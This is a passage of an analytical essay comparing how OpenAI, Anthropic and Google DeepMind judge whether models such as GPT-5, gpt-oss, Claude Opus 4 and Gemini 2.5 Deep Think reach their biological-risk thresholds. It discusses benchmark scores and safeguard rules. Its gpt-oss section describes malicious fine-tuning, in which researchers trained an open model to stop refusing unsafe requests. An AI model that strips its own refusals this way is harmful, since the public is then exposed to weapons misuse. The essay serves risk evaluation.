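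A critic could instead try to show that the updates would add little, or that OpenAI could put safeguards in place quickly once it needed them. But that would take evidence about OpenAI's training plans and internal procedures, and outsiders have little such evidence. Even if the critic succeeded, the word "primarily" allows for the ordinary precautionary reason as well, that GPT-5 thinking itself might already be High.

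The best argument for the precautionary rating is that safeguards have faults, and it is better to find them before a model is dangerous. GPT-5 thinking was the first High-rated model that OpenAI offered through its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. OpenAI often can't tell the end users of those products apart, so it introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each user. It also hired 19 biology specialists to attack the system for ten days. OpenAI counted 46 reports of possible ways around the model's refusals, three of which contained information that it thought practically useful for weapons development. Its monitor would have blocked all three. The UK AI Security Institute found one attack that got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card.

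But the same argument would have led to a High rating for o3 as well. OpenAI could also have prepared without giving the rating, as it had done with o3's biological monitor. The rating added an obligation to have the safeguards approved before release. That is a reasonable motive for rating a model early, but a rating given for that reason is little evidence of what the model can do.

### High by precedent

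By the end of 2025 OpenAI had added GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to the GPT-5 family. Early in 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. In the introduction to the model's card, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High on biology "like other recent models", with the safeguards it used for the rest of the family. OpenAI also reused the sentence about having no definitive evidence, this time for cybersecurity, where it was rating a model High for the first time.

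In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to treat" GPT-5.4 Thinking as High, as it had done with GPT-5.2 Thinking. In the biology section, OpenAI reports four test results but does not say that evidence was missing or explain how the results support the rating. GPT-5.4 Thinking beat the experts in virology but was still below the 54% expert consensus on ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench it scored slightly above earlier models. It passed the expert consensus on tacit knowledge only if OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 65% to 83.8%. For cybersecurity, OpenAI explains in the same document that it could not be certain the model was High but could not rule it out. Readers of the biology section can't tell whether that rating is precautionary or based on demonstrated capability.

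Precedent can be a good reason for a precautionary rating. If OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.2 was High, and GPT-5.4 is at least as capable in biology, then OpenAI can't rule it out for GPT-5.4 either. But this reasoning only carries the same uncertainty over to the next model, so a long series of High ratings may look like accumulating evidence when each is based on the one before.

The original reason for the rating also no longer applied. OpenAI had rated GPT-5 thinking High to prepare for future updates, and by March 2026 it had released several successors. In the biology section for GPT-5.4, the company did not renew the argument for the next round of models, repeat that it couldn't tell whether the threshold had been crossed, or show that it had.

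OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High that spring as well. It was then more definite about GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life sciences model that it developed by training GPT-5.5 further. According to OpenAI, this model's biology evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below Critical. This appears to mean that the evaluations showed High capability, which is plausible for a model that OpenAI had deliberately made better at biology. But "threshold" could also refer to the tests' indicative thresholds, which OpenAI treats only as signs that a model may be High.

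| Model | Date | Admission that High is unproven | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | August 2025 | Stated | Readiness for updates |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Early 2026 | In the introduction, made only for cybersecurity | Precedent |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | Missing from the biology section | Precedent, with four test results |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | 2026 | Replaced by a positive finding | Biology evaluations |
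| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | Restored, as "precautionarily" | Three of four tests above their thresholds |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | "Precautionarily" again | Three of four tests above their thresholds |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 2026 | Missing | Same rating as GPT-5.6, with new test results |

### Three tests out of four

OpenAI gave its clearest reasoning in July 2026, when it released the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it considers laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, one of the main obstacles for a novice. Results on three of its four tests of this skill were above their indicative thresholds, so OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the models as High, adding that laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion. The *GPT-6 Astra System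 Card* (2026), published in September, gives the same reasoning and also reports three of four tests above their thresholds.

This was new evidence rather than precedent, and OpenAI published a threshold for each test. Later in September it also published results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the smaller models of that generation:

| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
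|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

Astra passes three tests only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a conservative upper bound. On the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, Astra's two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals, so it would have needed to get at least 10 of those 16 right to reach 80%. It probably would have, since it answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, unless the refused questions were much harder.

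Under this method, training a model to refuse more questions can raise its adjusted score even though the model knows no more than before. OpenAI acknowledged this and attributed most of the large jumps in Astra's reported scores to safety training. Testing a helpful-only version would avoid the guesswork, and OpenAI did so on several of Astra's tests for Critical. But SecureBio's results from 2025 show that a helpful-only version can also score worse than the ordinary one.

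The count also depends on the choice of threshold. For three of the four tests, OpenAI uses the score of the 80th-percentile expert. For tacit knowledge, it uses the experts' consensus, 80%, although the 80th-percentile expert scored 63%. With 63% as the threshold, Astra would pass without adjustment, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna would each pass three tests instead of two. But every model that OpenAI compared in August 2025, including o3, would also have passed.

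The GPT-5.6 models scored lower than GPT-5.5 on two tests, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI suspects that this reflects noise and saturation, meaning that the tests no longer distinguish between its best models. It didn't explain why TroubleshootingBench scores would level off at around 48%, when the models still seem to miss about half the questions. Another possibility is that the models had stopped getting better at troubleshooting. ProtocolQA scores also suggest this, with o3 at 43% in April 2025, GPT-5.6 Sol at 43.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6 Sol at 44.4% in September. The test conditions changed over that period, so small gains may have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of a large one.

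SecureBio's tests show much more progress. Between GPT-5 thinking and the strongest versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, scores rose from 41.4% to 53.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, from 53.7% to 68.4% on human pathogens and from 47.6% to 68.3% on World Class Biology. Astra then set a new virology record of 57.8%, counting only the questions it did not refuse. So OpenAI was right in August 2025 to expect that later models might be more capable, and its safeguards had been running for months when those models arrived. But these are written tests, so they don't settle whether any model passed the High threshold.

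OpenAI also hasn't said how many tests a model would have to fail to be rated below High. By its published scores, GPT-6 Sol and Luna each pass two tests, but OpenAI still rated them High, noting that it had made the same determination for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI dropped the word "precautionarily" when it summarised its ratings. At the start of its preparedness section on Astra, it said it had determined that the model reaches Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, as if the two ratings had the same kind of support. OpenAI explains only in the biology section that the High rating is precautionary. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November, kept the High rating in biology.

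### Fast and small models

For a long time, OpenAI was less cautious with models other than its main reasoning models. Its August 2025 rating named only GPT-5 thinking. The biological safeguards also covered the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini, but OpenAI did not list gpt-5-main, which received most ChatGPT questions, among the protected models. OpenAI gave no reason for this in the biology section.

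OpenAI calls its later fast models Instant. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) described GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model that the company was treating as High in biology and cybersecurity. GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant therefore did not have the rating, although GPT-5.2 Thinking did. The introduction to the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) contains no biology rating and no evidence that the model lacked the capability. OpenAI wrote only that its approach to safety was largely the same as for GPT-5.2 Instant.

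The Instant models may well have been weaker at biology, since they don't reason at length before answering. But a claim that they lacked High capability needs test results to support it. OpenAI had treated uncertainty as enough to rate GPT-5 thinking High, yet it seems to have accepted a lower rating for the Instant models without publishing a comparable assessment.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna High along with Sol, and said this was the first time that smaller, faster members of a model family had received a High rating in any category. That is true only if GPT-5.5 Instant does not count as a smaller, faster member of its family. In August, new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, and OpenAI rated both High again. It had also begun to tailor safeguards to each model's abilities, so a High rating is less of a burden for a small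 model, and two models with the same rating may have different protections.

GPT-6 Luna has the weakest test results of the GPT-6 models. It passed TroubleshootingBench by about two points and scored 34.9% on ProtocolQA, well below the 43% of o3, which OpenAI never rated High. Luna did better than o3 in virology, on SecureBio's test. OpenAI did not test Luna for Critical because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High, and GPT-5.6 Sol was not Critical. That inference is sound if the tests rank the two models correctly, since a weaker model should not reach a level that a stronger one has missed. GPT-6 Luna's High rating has no such support, because OpenAI compared it with the rating of GPT-5.6 Luna, and has not established that GPT-5.6 Luna was High.

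## The open-weight gpt-oss models, which OpenAI judged not to be High

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight reasoning models that anyone can download, run and modify. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group concluded that the larger model "did not reach High capability" in biology, even after OpenAI had retrained it to be as dangerous as possible. This was an inability argument. OpenAI had stopped using one for ChatGPT agent, launched less than three weeks earlier, and did not use one for GPT-5 thinking, launched two days later.

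When OpenAI runs a model on its own servers, it can block a dangerous reply, ban the user or withdraw the model. It has none of these controls over a copy on someone else's computer, and the copy's owner can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Tests of gpt-oss as released would therefore have revealed little about how people could misuse it.

### Training the model as a misuser would

Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an adversary who had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to do what such an adversary might do.

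First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. Then they trained it on biology questions with access to a web browser. They added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because the model had fallen furthest short of human experts on this task in early experiments.

They compared the result with a helpful-only version of o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The charts in Wallace and colleagues give these scores, in percent:

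| Test | Human experts | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss, fine-tuned | o3, helpful-only | Best of the three other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54 | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 |
| Tacit knowledge | 80 (consensus), 63 (80th percentile) | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 |
| Long answers to sensitive questions | 20 | 0 (refused) | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |

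The fine-tuned model and o3 were practically tied on the last two tests. On tacit knowledge, the fine-tuned model is one point ahead in the text of the paper, but o3 is first in the model card. The clear differences were on the two tests of finding and fixing laboratory errors. On ProtocolQA, o3 led by 11 points, or about 12 of the 108 questions.

### The inability argument

With its missing premises filled in, OpenAI's argument runs:

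1. Malicious fine-tuning brought out nearly everything a misuser could get from gpt-oss in biology.
2. The fine-tuned model was weaker than o3 on the biology tests.
3. A model that is weaker on these tests would also give a novice less help.
4. o3 is below High.
5. Therefore gpt-oss is below High, even after a capable misuser has retrained it.

The experiments support the first premise better than OpenAI's usual testing could, because malicious fine-tuning gives at least a rough idea of how much a test score could rise with better elicitation. It raised the ProtocolQA score by about 2 points and the TroubleshootingBench score by about 3, leaving the model 26 and 11 points short of the experts. To match them, further elicitation would have to add several times as many points as OpenAI's did. Having the model answer repeatedly and choosing its most common answer didn't help.

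Wallace and colleagues concede they may still have missed some of the model's ability because their training data was limited and their supporting software was basic. They also did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, as a determined adversary might. But o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on about twice as much biology text, did no better than gpt-oss on biology tests once both had stopped refusing. This suggests restoring the texts would not produce a quick improvement.

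Whether the second premise holds depends on which tests one counts. Wallace and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models did about as well as o3 on average on SecureBio's written tests. But SecureBio also ran practical tasks and questioned the model by hand, and according to OpenAI, it found overall that gpt-oss was below o3 in "reliability and depth". Gpt-oss also can't process images, which limits its use for laboratory problems that a novice would need to show it.

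The third premise requires only that the tests rank the two models correctly, not that they predict what a novice would achieve in a laboratory. Most arguments about biological capability require more of the tests.

The fourth premise is the weakest. OpenAI compared a specially trained gpt-oss with an o3 that had no such training. This is a strict test of whether gpt-oss is the weaker model, but it means that OpenAI never measured o3, its reference point, as thoroughly as gpt-oss. OpenAI had placed o3 on the cusp of High using ordinary elicitation. If o3 belongs in the undetermined band, a slightly weaker model may belong there too.

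### What the outside reviewers found

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. One recommendation was to leave ProtocolQA out of the thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI rejected this, saying that the test gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap.

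METR (2025) noted that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the exception, so its score seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would call a model High. (METR must have counted the tacit knowledge test as one that o3 passed, but o3 beat only the 80th-percentile expert's score on it, not the consensus score.) An earlier version of ProtocolQA had also overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested them all. METR added that o3 also fell below the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench, so the case for rating o3 below High no longer depended on one test.

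METR also asked for clear criteria for a High rating, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but it did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. OpenAI counted this recommendation among those it had adopted, while METR considered it only partly addressed. METR could check how well OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, but without the criteria it could not check whether the scores justified OpenAI's conclusion that the models were not High.

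The review was also narrow by design. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and it first shared fine-tuning results for o4-mini rather than gpt-oss. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its post. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request, but said its conclusions had not changed.

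Other commentators were fairly positive in reactions collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, praised the company for fine-tuning the model and publishing which recommendations it had rejected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests and thought that releasing the model made the world safer on balance. But he saw about a 25% chance that people would in hindsight consider gpt-oss-120b High.

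### Whether the three verdicts were consistent

OpenAI's best defence is that the models differed in the abilities that mattered. SecureBio found ChatGPT agent better than o3 at gathering and combining sources, and GPT-5 thinking slightly outscored o3 on TroubleshootingBench. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored clearly below o3 on both tests of laboratory troubleshooting. If the threshold is somewhere near o3, OpenAI could reasonably be unsure whether ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 thinking reached it and confident that gpt-oss did not.

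This defence is stronger because OpenAI had tried much harder to elicit gpt-oss's capabilities, so it had less reason to fear that users would later elicit far more. OpenAI had also rated GPT-5 thinking High mainly to prepare for its own future updates. That reason did not apply to gpt-oss, where the equivalent danger was that other people would improve the model. Malicious fine-tuning was meant to estimate how much they could improve it.

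The strongest argument against OpenAI starts with how it treated ProtocolQA scores. To explain why gpt-oss was not High, OpenAI cited its failure to reach the indicative thresholds for "complex protocol debugging tasks". ChatGPT agent had also scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA, but OpenAI rated it High. OpenAI therefore counted a failing score as evidence that gpt-oss lacked the capability, but was not reassured by one for ChatGPT agent.

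The scores on SecureBio's tests are also awkward for OpenAI. Here is the fine-tuned gpt-oss from the charts in Wallace and colleagues, next to the ordinary version of GPT-5 thinking:

| SecureBio test | gpt-oss, fine-tuned | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 53.6% | 53.7% |
| Molecular biology | 48.8% | 48.0% |
| World-class biology | 47.9% | 47.6% |
| Virology, text-only questions | 36.4% | 46.0% |

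The fine-tuned gpt-oss and GPT-5 thinking have nearly identical scores on three tests, and GPT-5 thinking is well ahead in virology. These results come from different rounds of testing, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss had a browser, so small differences mean little. But it is hard to explain from these tests alone why OpenAI was sure about one model but not the other.

The indicative thresholds that OpenAI published in 2026 don't clearly separate the two models either. The fine-tuned gpt-oss would have passed only one of the four tests, virology, which supports OpenAI's judgment that it was not High. But GPT-5 thinking would probably have passed only virology too, since its other scores were close to o3's.

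There is good evidence that gpt-oss was weaker in biology than ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 thinking, though the gap was small on some tests. The evidence that gpt-oss was below High is not as good, because it depends on o3's rating, and OpenAI had since rated two models High that were only slightly better than o3 or about equal to it. Whether the evidence is enough depends on the standard of proof, as Greenblatt's estimate shows. A 75% chance that a model is below High may be enough to conclude that it is probably below High, but it doesn't rule out that the model is High.

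More elicitation can't fully explain why the verdicts differed, because OpenAI chose which models to use it on. Adler pointed out that the company had once committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously and later dropped the commitment. OpenAI could have fine-tuned ChatGPT agent as it did the gpt-oss models. The results might have justified the High rating directly or shown more clearly how far the agent was from the threshold.

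### The cost of a High rating for an open model

A High rating meant preparing safeguards before releasing ChatGPT agent, but it would probably have prevented the release of gpt-oss, because OpenAI's safeguards would not have remained effective on downloaded copies.

A simple calculation shows how this could affect a precautionary rating. Let *p* be the probability that a model is High, *F* the loss from rating it High by mistake, and *M* the loss from failing to rate it High when it is. A developer minimizes the expected loss by rating the model High when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

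Suppose that for a hosted model *F* is 1 and *M* is 19. The developer should rate the model High if there is more than a 5% chance that it is High. If an open release raises *F* to 10, because a mistaken High rating means giving up the release, the cutoff rises to about 34%. At Greenblatt's figure of 25%, the developer would rate a hosted model High but not an open one.

However, an open release also raises *M*. OpenAI can later add safeguards to a hosted model or withdraw the model, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. If *M* rises tenfold along with *F*, the cutoff returns to 5%, and the developer should rate the open model High at 25% as well. The loss from giving up a release therefore justifies a more lenient standard only if it grows by a larger factor than the harm from an irreversible mistake.

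OpenAI presented its verdict as a finding about capability. It did not defend the verdict by citing the consequences of a High rating, which are no evidence of what a model can do. But those consequences may have affected how OpenAI resolved its remaining doubt. That would explain why the company was cautious when this meant adding safeguards it had already built, but wanted more evidence when a High rating would have meant cancelling a product. The published documents don't show whether the consequences influenced the verdict.

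OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what misusers could already get. It found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the three other open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. But gpt-oss did significantly better than all three on TroubleshootingBench, and Mowshowitz thought one of the charts showed a potentially substantial jump.

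Mowshowitz accepted combining an absolute limit with a relative one, provided that a different result would really have stopped the release. He worried that developers could repeat the process, each releasing a model only slightly better than the last. Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical without any clear jump. OpenAI had used this reasoning to rate ChatGPT agent High. For gpt-oss, a small improvement over existing open models counted in favour of release, and only the comparison with o3 and the human experts limited how far such steps could go.

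### Open models since gpt-oss

By 2026 the open models available for comparison were much stronger. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 in general capability but far behind on safety. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in biology, and in April 2026 SecureBio found that the model exceeded human expert scores on all of SecureBio's written biology tests. GLM-5.2 may not be as close to GPT-5.5 in biology as in general capability, but OpenAI had also rated GPT-5.5's immediate predecessors High, so a comparable open model might well fall in the undetermined band.

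A developer that now compared a new open model only with existing ones could therefore release a model considerably more capable than gpt-oss and still find that it added little. To argue that the new model was below High, the developer would need a reference point that stays fixed as other open models improve. o3 can serve as that reference point only for models that score below it, and only while o3 itself is still rated below High.

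## Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

In May 2025, two months before OpenAI's first High rating, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards that it had not shown to be necessary. Google DeepMind did much the same when it launched Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August. Within about three months, three rival developers had each built a model without being able to determine whether it had reached their own biological threshold, and all three had added safeguards, though under different rules.

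### The doubt about Claude Opus 4

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of Anthropic safeguards that make a model harder to misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and make its weights harder for non-state attackers to steal. A model needs these safeguards if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic measures this help against what people could do with the tools available in 2023, which included early chatbots, whereas OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021.

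Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed this threshold, but could not clearly rule it out. It calls the safeguards a "precautionary, provisional action". Claude Sonnet 3.7, released earlier that year, had not needed them because it was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). With Opus 4, the company could no longer argue that its model lacked the capability.

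Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, which can show that a model lacks a capability but not that it has one. Showing that it has one requires what Anthropic calls a rule-in evaluation, a harder test that is usually a trial with human participants.

| Test | Line set in advance | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the capability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
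| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

The long tasks measure whether a model with software tools can complete multi-step virology work, and each model had five attempts. Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on one task and scored in the middle range on the other, where Anthropic's rule is to investigate further. Most of the improvement over Sonnet 3.7 came from computer-based design work rather than laboratory procedures, so these scores are weak evidence about what a novice could do in a laboratory.

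The other two tests did little to show whether Opus 4 had the capability. Even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so Anthropic considered that test saturated. Sonnet 3.7 had also beaten the experts on 18 of the knowledge questions, and Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on these questions. Opus 4's lower score counts against its having the capability, but Anthropic thought the human grading was unreliable.

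Expert opinion seems to have mattered more. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but they also saw critical errors that would have caused many real attackers to fail. Some outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried before. The result of Anthropic's trial with human participants was also too close to its limit to be reassuring.

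Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both long tasks, so neither result ruled the capability out. Anthropic nevertheless found it below the threshold and released it under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards. The company had other grounds, including Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. But in the system card it noted only that Sonnet 4 was below the rule-*in* line on the long tasks, which is much easier to satisfy than being below the rule-out line. In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 63.5%.

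Anthropic also had reasons besides the tests for its decision on Opus 4. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start finding their faults. OpenAI gave almost the same reason in August for rating GPT-5 thinking High. Anthropic would presumably have launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards even if the scores had been somewhat lower, so we can infer little from the launch alone about how dangerous the company thought the model was.

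### What Anthropic had to show

The rule that applied to Opus 4 is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May. To keep a model under ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that it was unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". These are techniques such as better prompting, supporting software and fine-tuning, which can raise a finished model's performance. The showing had four parts:

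- **Threat models:** a compelling case that Anthropic had identified the most likely and most serious ways of causing harm, and was not leaving a substantial risk untested.
- **Tests:** strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, with a check that its failures were not due to flaws in the tests.
- **Elicitation:** a demonstration that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful results, even from a version without safety training.
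- **Forecasts:** informal estimates of how far more training and better elicitation would raise the scores before the next full round of tests.

If Anthropic could not show all this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic anticipates a "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still can't rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

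In the notation used earlier, Anthropic had to make a case that *s* + *g* + *d*, the measured ability plus what better elicitation and later updates could add, was below the threshold *T*. If the case failed, the model got the safeguards. The policy gives no numbers for *g* or *d*. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the threshold. It dropped this requirement in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

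The rule specified what happened if the argument for safety failed, but the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it had failed. They accepted the argument for Sonnet 4, whose scores were in the middle zone.

Anthropic's public explanation was unclear about whether its policy required stronger safeguards for Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company was required to apply them if it had not determined that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. A few paragraphs later, it describes Anthropic's caution with Opus 4 as something the policy "allows". The system card implies that Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, in which case the safeguards were compulsory.

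The policy also required Anthropic to confirm that Opus 4 did not need the next set of safeguards, ASL-4. The biological threshold for ASL-4 was substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on tests of creative biology and short computational tasks, and could not complete them consistently even with specialised tools. Expert testers thought it unlikely to give specialists much help with new kinds of threat. Anthropic concluded that the model was far from this threshold.

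Obsolete's *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and had not publicly done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The objection is partly right. Version 2.2 described the capability that would call for ASL-4, so Anthropic had a definition of what it needed to rule out, but it did not describe the safeguards. If Anthropic had been unable to rule the capability out, it would have had no published standard to apply.

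### Google DeepMind's alarm below the threshold

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the one for weapons of mass destruction, CBRN Uplift Level 1, if it can significantly help an actor with few resources to carry out scientific procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses, and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The baseline is the actor's ability without generative AI.

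Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, Google DeepMind also runs "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" set below each critical level. A model that reaches the threshold may be getting close to the critical level, so Google DeepMind studies it more closely but does not automatically conclude that it is dangerous.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any critical level. Deep Think, a reasoning model from the same family that explores several hypotheses in parallel, was different enough for Google DeepMind to run its full evaluations again. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach the alert threshold, and that the company needed further study to decide whether it had reached the critical level itself. The table of results lists these weapons as needing more evaluation, while most of the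 other entries are "CCL not reached".

Google DeepMind treats its multiple-choice questions as rule-out tests, because the knowledge they cover is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. Deep Think scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on all of these benchmarks, so the tests could not rule the capability out. Its answers to open-ended questions were often more detailed than earlier models' answers, and sometimes more accurate, but they did not consistently help with all the most difficult steps.

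The company says it based its decision mainly on the model's general capabilities and the opinions of 15 experts, eight internal and seven external. They tested the model and estimated how much it would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the attacker's chance of success without the model, but thought it helped substantially more than web searches with some stages. Other outside testers, whose results were still interim, found occasional errors that only an expert would notice. Such errors matter a lot for this threshold because an attacker with few resources may have no expert to catch them.

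Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for biology, but Google DeepMind gave no number for that threshold and withheld the details of its threat models to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the experts' estimates were near the threshold or well past it.

Google DeepMind could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, so it launched the model with measures to block dangerous answers, monitor use and disable accounts. An internal council reviewed an argument that these measures were adequate. The company's protection of the model's weights already met the standard it requires for the critical level. Google DeepMind treated Deep Think much like a model that had reached that level, without officially deciding whether it had.

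Reaching an alert threshold does not always leave a model's status undetermined. Deep Think reached one of the cybersecurity alert thresholds, as Gemini 2.5 Pro already had, but Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had not reached the critical level because it still struggled with the hardest challenges.

### Three rules for an undetermined model

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, August 2025 | OpenAI, July and August 2025 |
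|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Tools of 2023 | No generative AI | Tools of 2021 |
| When the evidence is inconclusive | The company must act as though the model has passed | An alert leads to further study | The company may apply the High label |
| How it described its model | ASL-3 safeguards, threshold undetermined | Alert reached, critical level undetermined | Treated as High |

Anthropic's rule is the strictest on paper. OpenAI placed o3 on the cusp of High, which is hardly "sufficiently below" the threshold, so under a rule like Anthropic's, OpenAI would probably have had to treat o3 as High three months before ChatGPT agent. The gpt-oss models would have been even harder to release. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning resembles the elicitation that Anthropic required, but OpenAI's argument also depended on o3's uncertain rating. Anthropic also noted that once a developer has released a model's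 weights, it may be "difficult or impossible" to show that safeguards resist attack.

The drawback of requiring developers to show that a model lacks a capability is that tests become less informative as models improve. Once models pass every quick test, a developer can't show this for any strong model, whether or not the model would help a novice. The rule then no longer distinguishes between strong models and requires safeguards for all of them.

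Google DeepMind's design handles the uncertainty differently. If the alarm is at a level *A* below *T*, the gap *T* − *A* is a fixed allowance for better elicitation and future updates, so the company doesn't have to estimate *g* and *d* for each model. This works only if the gap is wide enough. A model that improves suddenly could go from below *A* to above *T* between two rounds of tests, although the company also evaluates models that look like exceptional jumps.

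The greatest advantage of Google DeepMind's approach is that it tells readers both that the model reached the early warning threshold and that the company does not yet know whether it has the dangerous capability. But the model card sets no deadline for finding out, so a model could keep its undetermined status until a successor replaced it.

OpenAI's approach gives the company the most freedom, because the framework doesn't require the High label when OpenAI is unsure. The label makes the consequences clear, since everyone knows which safeguards a High model needs. But it doesn't show how strong the evidence is, because a precautionary High and a demonstrated High look the same unless OpenAI explains which it is.

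Anthropic had largely avoided this problem by redefining its safety levels in October 2024. The levels had previously referred to both models and groups of safeguards, but now referred only to the safeguards. Anthropic could therefore apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 without implying anything about what the model could do. OpenAI's "High capability" describes the model, so using it as a precaution stretches its meaning.

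### Later Gemini and Claude models

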